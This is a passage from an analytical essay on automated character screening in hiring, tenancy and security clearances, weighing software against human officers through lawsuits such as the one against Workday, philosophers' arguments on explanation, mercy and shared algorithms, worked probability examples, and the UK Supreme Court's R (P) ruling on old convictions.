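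A vendor may test more thoroughly in private, but applicants may never see the results. A Workday spokesperson said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that the company rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it.

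Vendor contracts mainly settle who pays for a wrong decision. Chang points out that Workday already negotiates indemnity clauses, in which one side agrees to cover the other's losses. Having to pay can make a vendor more careful, but an applicant can't use someone else's contract to get an explanation. A contract can also assign checking to the party less likely to do it, as CoreLogic's contract with AppFolio did.

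Certification has a similar limit, because it usually covers a product and not each customer's settings. Two landlords could use the same certified version of CrimSAFE and refuse different people, if one ignores pending charges and the other counts seven years of them. A certifier would also have to examine the settings, and check again after each update.

Having a named officer doesn't guarantee accountability either. The government paid USIS performance awards during years when, it later alleged, the company was skipping required reviews. An organization can also blame the wrong person. In the Arroyo case, the easiest employee to name was the leasing agent, who had the least information and hadn't chosen any of the rules.

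### Testing the software instead

Defenders of automation can reply that questioning an officer reveals less than it seems to. An officer who refused an applicant because of their accent can write down respectable reasons instead, and may not even know that the accent was the cause. A supervisor can't test for this by having the officer judge the same applicant afresh with a different accent.

Software makes it possible to run this kind of test on every case. To find out whether a score penalizes age, an expert could take 100,000 old applications, change the graduation dates and count how many scores changed. The vendor could then correct the fault for all its customers at once, while retraining hundreds of recruiters would take months and work better on some than on others. If the vendor had kept good logs, it could also rescore the people the software had wrongly marked down.

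Lin used related reasoning when she let older applicants pursue the age claim as a group. She thought common evidence could show whether the system disadvantages them, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The plaintiffs now argue that Workday applied common screening logic across employers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

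Workday disputes this, saying that two companies built the three features at issue using different training data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It also says most customers have never used the feature that compares applicants' skills with a job posting, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. If Workday is right, one test could not clear or condemn its software for every employer. A central fix might also leave a customer's bad setting in place, so each employer would need to test its own version.

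Somebody also has to run the tests and choose what to vary. ICE's résumé tool misread the word "officer" for more than a month, although a handful of sample résumés would have exposed the error. Rarer problems are harder to anticipate. A tester might well test CrimSAFE on old convictions and common names but not think to include an applicant whose injuries had made the charge against him irrelevant.

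## Arguments for and against the substitution

Better testing would make screening software easier to correct, but some philosophers and lawyers would object to the software even if it made fewer mistakes than a person. Others think organizations owe applicants a good decision, whether a person or software makes it.

### Accuracy and equal treatment

The main argument for using software has three premises:

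1. What matters most, to the applicant and to everyone the decision affects, is that the decision is correct.
2. For many kinds of prediction, a formula makes fewer mistakes than a person.
3. Software gives two applicants with the same facts the same answer, while an officer's answer may depend on mood, prejudice or the previous file.

If these premises are true, keeping the officer means accepting more errors and more favoritism so that a human signs the decision. The second premise has good support for outcomes like missed court dates but very little for rare ones like espionage.

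Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle, and perhaps never will be. They therefore criticize the assumption that human decisions are so flawed that machines will improve them. They also argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted, which changes the decision itself. Adding a human reviewer may not help, because people often review algorithms' output badly.

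The point about counting applies to tenant screening. A landlord might start by asking whether Mary Louis would be a good tenant and end up asking whether her score is high enough. Software may check scores very consistently, but that doesn't make it better at judging whether she would be a good tenant.

Defenders of software can reply that people don't always do better with richer information. For example, recruiters who had recordings of job interviews predicted less well than an AI tool that had only transcripts. The point about bad reviewers could be a reason either to keep software out of a decision or to let it decide alone.

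The third premise is true only of recorded facts. If only the amount of debt is recorded, a formula gives an applicant with hospital bills the same answer as a gambler who owes the same amount. An officer might consider the cause of the debt, but might also be influenced by the applicant's accent. Whether software treats people more equally than officers do therefore depends on which unrecorded differences officers respond to.

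### A right to a well-calibrated decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq finds no justification for a general right to a human decision. He considers four possible grounds: overall accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the lack of reasoned and individual treatment, and the wider effects on society. He concentrates on government decisions, so his argument applies more directly to clearances and visas than to screening by private landlords.

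A difficult example comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq counters the argument for human review by saying that people whom the software correctly refused will also appeal, sometimes with false stories, and that the reviewer won't always be able to tell. The people who appeal may also be the richest or best informed, not the ones with the best cases. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who get their children's deservedly low grades raised.

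Suppose software refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Fifty of those 100 appeal, and a reviewer clears 40, leaving 60 wrongly refused. If 200 of the rightly refused also appeal and the reviewer wrongly clears 50 of them, the total number of mistakes rises from 100 to 110. If the reviewer wrongly clears only 10, the total falls to 70.

Huq's objection is therefore stronger when an applicant says that he has become more responsible than when he says that a conviction belongs to a namesake. Fingerprints can settle a claim of mistaken identity, and a guilty person gains little by lying, but the reviewer has much less to check when an applicant claims to have changed.

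Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would also cover due process, privacy and equality. Courts and regulators would examine how well a tool works overall and whether it could work better. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

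In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, 20 percent of the people with a score of 20 percent turn out to be unsuitable. If 1 percent of applicants are unsuitable, a program that gives everyone a risk of 1 percent is calibrated, but it is useless for distinguishing suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. A calibrated score can also overstate one person's risk, as Ana's did in the earlier tenant example.

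A calibrated tool can also treat groups very differently. Suppose the same tool screens 1,000 people from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 300 |
| Unsuitable people among the flagged | 50 (50%) | 150 (50%) |
| Unsuitable people among the rest | 45 (5%) | 35 (5%) |
| Suitable people flagged | 50 of 905 (5.5%) | 150 of 815 (18.4%) |

Flagged people are equally likely to be unsuitable in both groups, but a suitable person in Group B is more than three times as likely to be flagged as one in Group A, because unsuitable people are more common in Group B. Huq acknowledges that when groups differ, making one measure of false alarms equal makes another unequal, and adds that human decisions can have the same problem, with more errors overall. He is right that returning to human officers wouldn't solve it, but someone still has to choose which kind of equality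 the right protects.

Huq also would not use a machine when there is no good measurable outcome to predict, or when the decision requires a moral judgment. Both limits matter for character screening, because honesty is much harder to measure than unpaid rent, and whether a theft at 19 should still count against someone at 34 is largely a moral question. By Huq's criteria, software could predict who will pay the rent, but it probably shouldn't decide who is trustworthy.

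### The case nobody foresaw

People who want a human in the process often believe that each case deserves assessment on its own merits. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Justice sometimes requires judging a case without comparing it with earlier cases or generalizing from them.
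2. People write rules with certain cases in mind, and statistical models learn from past ones, so both work by generalizing.
3. Some cases have a decisive feature that nobody anticipated.
4. Only a person can recognize such a feature and respond to it.

Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms used in courts rely on patterns in populations, while the law has traditionally tried to look closely at the individual.

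Mikhail Arroyo's case illustrates the third premise well, because CrimSAFE had no setting for a brain injury that made theft unlikely.

But human adjudicators generalize too. One who excuses a hospital debt is relying on a belief that people who fall behind because of illness usually manage their money well otherwise. Without a belief of this kind, the adjudicator could not infer anything from the hospital bills about what the applicant will do next.

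A defender of individual justice can answer that a person can draw on more generalizations. A tenant score uses only the few its designers built in, while a leasing agent can use anything she knows about the world, including what she knows about brain injuries. This reply is good against fixed rules and simple scores but weaker against large language models, which became widely available only after Binns's article appeared. If Mikhail's mother had written a letter explaining his condition, a current model could probably have worked out why the shoplifting charge no longer mattered.

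Someone would still have to allow the model to make exceptions to the landlord's rule, which would be risky with models like those that gave identical résumés different scores. If models become more reliable, the argument for human vetting will depend more on moral authority, because a model may detect the same unusual facts a person would.

Judging each applicant individually also conflicts with equal treatment, because an officer who makes an exception treats one applicant differently from the others. Exceptions may lead to worse decisions too, since managers who often overruled a hiring test made worse hires. An organization could allow exceptions but require the officer to state the unusual fact behind each one, so that later applicants in similar circumstances get the same consideration.

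### Judges who can be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to judgment themselves. Their objection to machine judges doesn't depend on how accurate the machines are. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant, which gives her decision a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes the verdict a form of self-rule. Because a machine can't go to prison, they argue, it shouldn't send people there, and the legal system won't be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants.

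The argument that people who judge others should be vulnerable to the same process was developed for criminal juries, and it applies unevenly to character screening. A clearance adjudicator presumably has to pass a background investigation too, but a landlord with a thousand apartments is unlikely to go through tenant screening. An engineer who builds hiring software may well apply for her next job through it. If vulnerability to the process is what matters, she may have a better claim to judge applicants than the landlord does.

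*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that reversing roles is a means to other ends. If AI judges can achieve those ends in another way, role reversal may be necessary only when the judges are human. For example, a juror may be more careful because she fears facing trial herself, but designers could perhaps make a machine careful directly.

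Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), argues that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that mercy is essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. A designer could program software to overlook every first offense, but the software would only be applying a rule, whereas mercy seems to require someone who could refuse it and chooses not to.

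Huq answers that nobody has a right to mercy, since it is by definition up to the person who grants it. This is a persuasive objection to a legal right, but an employer could still have good reason to keep someone in the process who can give an applicant a second chance. However, an employer who overlooks a theft may be risking customers' money without their consent, so mercy is easiest to defend when the decision-maker bears most of the risk.

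### A right to an explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh is less concerned with who decides than with whether the applicant can understand the decision. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues from an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. This is the ability to represent your interests and values to decision-makers and to adjust your behavior to their rules. Her argument has four main steps:

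1. Informed self-advocacy is important to people in hierarchical institutions that they can't easily avoid.
2. Opaque decisions seriously threaten it.
3. To protect it, people need explanations of how the rules produced a decision and what justifies those rules.
4. Institutions can provide such explanations at a tolerable cost.

Kate Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to these explanations. An applicant can usually avoid any particular landlord or employer, but most people have to rent or work somewhere, so the argument plausibly covers private screening. Stanford HAI's interview with her, *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), uses banks and landlords as examples.

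Mary Louis would have benefited from both kinds of explanation. She would have learned which entries in her file had lowered her score, and SafeRent would have had to defend counting old debts while ignoring a voucher that paid most of her rent. European law, as the EU's top court has interpreted it, mainly provides the first kind.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations that defenders of a right to explanation want. These may be difficult or impossible to extract, so she recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. The objection is serious for large language models, because their explanations may not describe how they reached a score.

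An organization could respond by choosing a simpler system for decisions that people need to contest. The government's automatic clearance software, for example, can identify which rule a file failed. A simpler system may be less accurate, which makes the fourth step the hardest to defend. Monitoring outcomes can reveal that too many voucher holders are refused because of their scores, but a refused applicant can't learn from it what to put in an appeal.

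Vredenburgh's argument is best understood as a case against opaque decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. A loan officer who refuses someone on a hunch is as opaque as a secret formula, and a program with short, published rules may be more open than either.

### People who change

A judgment of character concerns what someone is like now, but most of the evidence is about the past. Records also tend to preserve failures and leave out improvement, so a database will show an arrest for drunk driving but not the five years of sobriety that followed. An officer can ask what has changed since the arrest. Huq mentions public concern that scores used to detect child abuse ignore parents' efforts to turn their lives around.

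A statistician might reply that years without a new arrest are themselves evidence of change. Suppose half of the people with a particular conviction have reformed and have a 2 percent chance of a new conviction each year. The other half haven't, and their chance is 20 percent. The probability that someone has reformed then rises with each year without a new conviction:

| Years without a new conviction | Probability of having reformed |
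|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 31 | 99.8% |

A score that takes into account the years since a conviction could reflect a reform that happened long ago. A rule that counts a conviction forever leaves out some of the best evidence available, and a human officer could easily make the same mistake.

In an automated screening, a person who stopped stealing last year looks almost the same as one who hasn't been caught. An investigator could talk to his employer or confirm that he finished a treatment program. Huq's worry about false stories is serious here, because anyone with a record has a reason to say he has changed. An investigator therefore improves on the automated decision only by finding evidence of change that an unreformed applicant would struggle to produce.

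### One system, many employers

The arguments so far concern a single decision. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2021) argues that the larger problem appears when many organizations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data.

Human decision-makers each have their own criteria, some good, some bad and some arbitrary. Creel and Hellman argue that one arbitrary refusal doesn't necessarily wrong anyone, since the applicant can try elsewhere. If a single system replaces thousands of human decision-makers, the same applicant may fail everywhere for the same bad reason.

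Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects a suitable applicant with probability 0.1. If they decide independently, the probability that all five reject her is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they all use one system that always gives her the same answer, it is one in ten. For 100,000 suitable applicants, the expected results are:

| | Five independent decisions | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
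| Total wrongful rejections | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| People whom no employer rejects | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| People whom all five reject | 1 | 10,000 |

The error rate is the same in both columns, so an audit of any one employer would find no difference. Fewer people are wrongly rejected under the shared system, but its wrongful rejections fall on the same 10,000 people, who can't get any of the five jobs.

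The independent column understates how many suitable applicants all five human employers would reject, because employers often share prejudices. Suppose 5 percent of suitable applicants have something in their past, such as a long gap in employment, that leads each employer to reject them with probability 0.6. If the average rejection rate is still 10 percent, all five employers will reject about 390 of the 100,000. That is far more than the one expected if their decisions were independent, but far fewer than the 10,000 expected if their decisions were identical.

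Employers can also lose from sharing a system. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that a group of organizations can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than each organization's own judgment.

For example, suppose two employers, in random order, each hire one of three applicants, one outstanding and two ordinary. An algorithm ranks the outstanding applicant first 65 percent of the time, while each employer's own recruiter does so only 55 percent of the time. When the algorithm or a recruiter doesn't rank her first, she is equally likely to be ranked second or third.

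If both employers use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices and miss her whenever it ranks her third, which happens 17.5 percent of the time. If both rely on recruiters, the first employer misses her 45 percent of the time. The second employer's recruiter then independently assesses the remaining two applicants and picks her about two-thirds of the time, so together they miss her about 15 percent of the time. Even so, each employer improves its own chance of hiring her by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both may end up using it.

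A vendor can correct a shared system for every employer at once, but only if someone discovers the mistake, and a rejected applicant may see only a series of form emails. Results are less uniform when employers choose different settings, but that doesn't help an applicant whose name is attached to a stranger's conviction in a database that all those employers use.

### Old convictions before the UK Supreme Court

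Many of these disagreements are older than AI. In the UK Supreme Court case *In the matter of an application by Lorraine Gallagher for Judicial Review* (2019), also known as *R (P)*, four people challenged fixed rules about old convictions. A clerk could have applied these rules by hand.

People in the UK who apply for certain sensitive jobs, including work with children or vulnerable adults, need a certificate of their criminal record. At the time, the certificate automatically included these items:

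- listed violent and sexual offenses, however old
- convictions that had led to a custodial sentence
- other convictions and cautions from the past 11 years, or five and a half years if the person was a minor
- every conviction, if the person had more than one

In 1999, P received a caution for stealing a sandwich. A few months later, a court convicted her of stealing a book worth 99 pence and of failing to return to court. She was homeless at the time and had undiagnosed schizophrenia. She later qualified as a teaching assistant but couldn't find work, which she blamed on the disclosure of her record.

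W had a conviction for an assault in 1982, when he was 16, during a fight on the way home from school. He had not offended since, and at 47 he began training to teach English to adults. Lorraine Gallagher had convictions for carrying her children without proper seatbelts. G received police reprimands at 13 for sexual offenses, after prosecutors decided that prosecuting him wasn't in the public interest.

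Lord Sumption, writing for the majority, held that the government could use categories instead of assessing each case individually. He gave four main reasons. First, the employer would make the final decision, and only the employer could judge whether a conviction mattered for a particular job. Second, there was little evidence that employers generally refused everyone with a record. Third, applicants needed clear rules so that they knew what to disclose on a form. Fourth, there were about four million applications a year in England and Wales.

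He nevertheless rejected two of the rules. The rule on multiple convictions was supposed to identify people with a tendency to offend, but he found it "incapable of indicating a propensity" because it applied regardless of how serious or similar the offenses were or how far apart they happened. Gallagher's first drive had produced four convictions because four people in the car were without proper seatbelts. He also rejected the automatic disclosure of warnings and reprimands given to children. These were meant to teach someone whose "moral bearings are still in the course of formation", and disclosing them to employers years later would defeat that purpose.

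W lost in the Supreme Court, although the Court of Appeal had found it hard to see how his conviction was relevant 31 years later. Lord Sumption replied that any system of categories produces some unfair results, and that the court had to judge the category, not its effect on W. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Supreme Court's Decision regarding Criminal Records Disclosure* (2019) notes that Lord Kerr dissented.

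This approach closely resembles Huq's. The court examined whether the rules worked well enough overall and found fault with the one that did not measure what it was meant to. That helped P and Gallagher but not W, who complained that a reasonable rule fitted him badly.

The argument that people change helped G, because the court accepted that a child's character is still developing. It didn't help W, although three decades without another offense are better evidence of reform than most applicants could offer. Lord Sumption worried that a time limit for violent and sexual offenses could hide the worst cases, and that a more refined rule would have to distinguish people who had offended again. Software could now apply such a rule instantly, but applicants would still have to understand it, so his concern about clarity would remain.

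His first reason is the most important for automated screening. The court could tolerate a crude rule because the certificate went to an employer, and a code of practice required the employer to discuss it with the applicant before withdrawing an offer. If the employer's software rejects everyone whose certificate isn't blank, nobody considers whether W's fight matters. *R (P)* therefore supports using a fixed rule to collect information for a person to judge, but gives no comparable support to using one to refuse people.

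### Refusing people and clearing them

Several of these arguments apply much more strongly to automatic refusal than to automatic clearance. Someone the software clears doesn't need mercy and usually has no decision to contest. She loses nothing if the software has no record of how she has changed since an old arrest. Huq's limit on moral judgments also matters less when a file is clean, because there is no misconduct to forgive or excuse.

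The public still has an interest in correct clearances, and two of the arguments also apply to them. A dangerous person may pass every rule because nobody foresaw a case like theirs. People can also change for the worse, and their records may not show it for years. These are reasons to check a sample of cleared files and keep looking for new evidence, but they don't require an officer to read every file, particularly where a mistaken clearance would do little harm.

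A shared system affects wrongful rejections and wrongful clearances differently. Suppose each of five employers has a 10 percent chance of wrongly clearing a violent applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one clears him is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If they share one system, the chance is only 10 percent, although he can then get past all five. Sharing a system can therefore make it harder for an unsuitable person to find an employer that will clear him, even though it also shuts 10,000 suitable people out of every job.

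The distinction between clearing and refusing works only when clearing one person doesn't take a place from another. The government can clear 100,000 people for building passes without turning anyone away. But when software picks 50 of 5,000 job applicants for interviews and nobody reads the other applications, the software has also refused 4,950 people.
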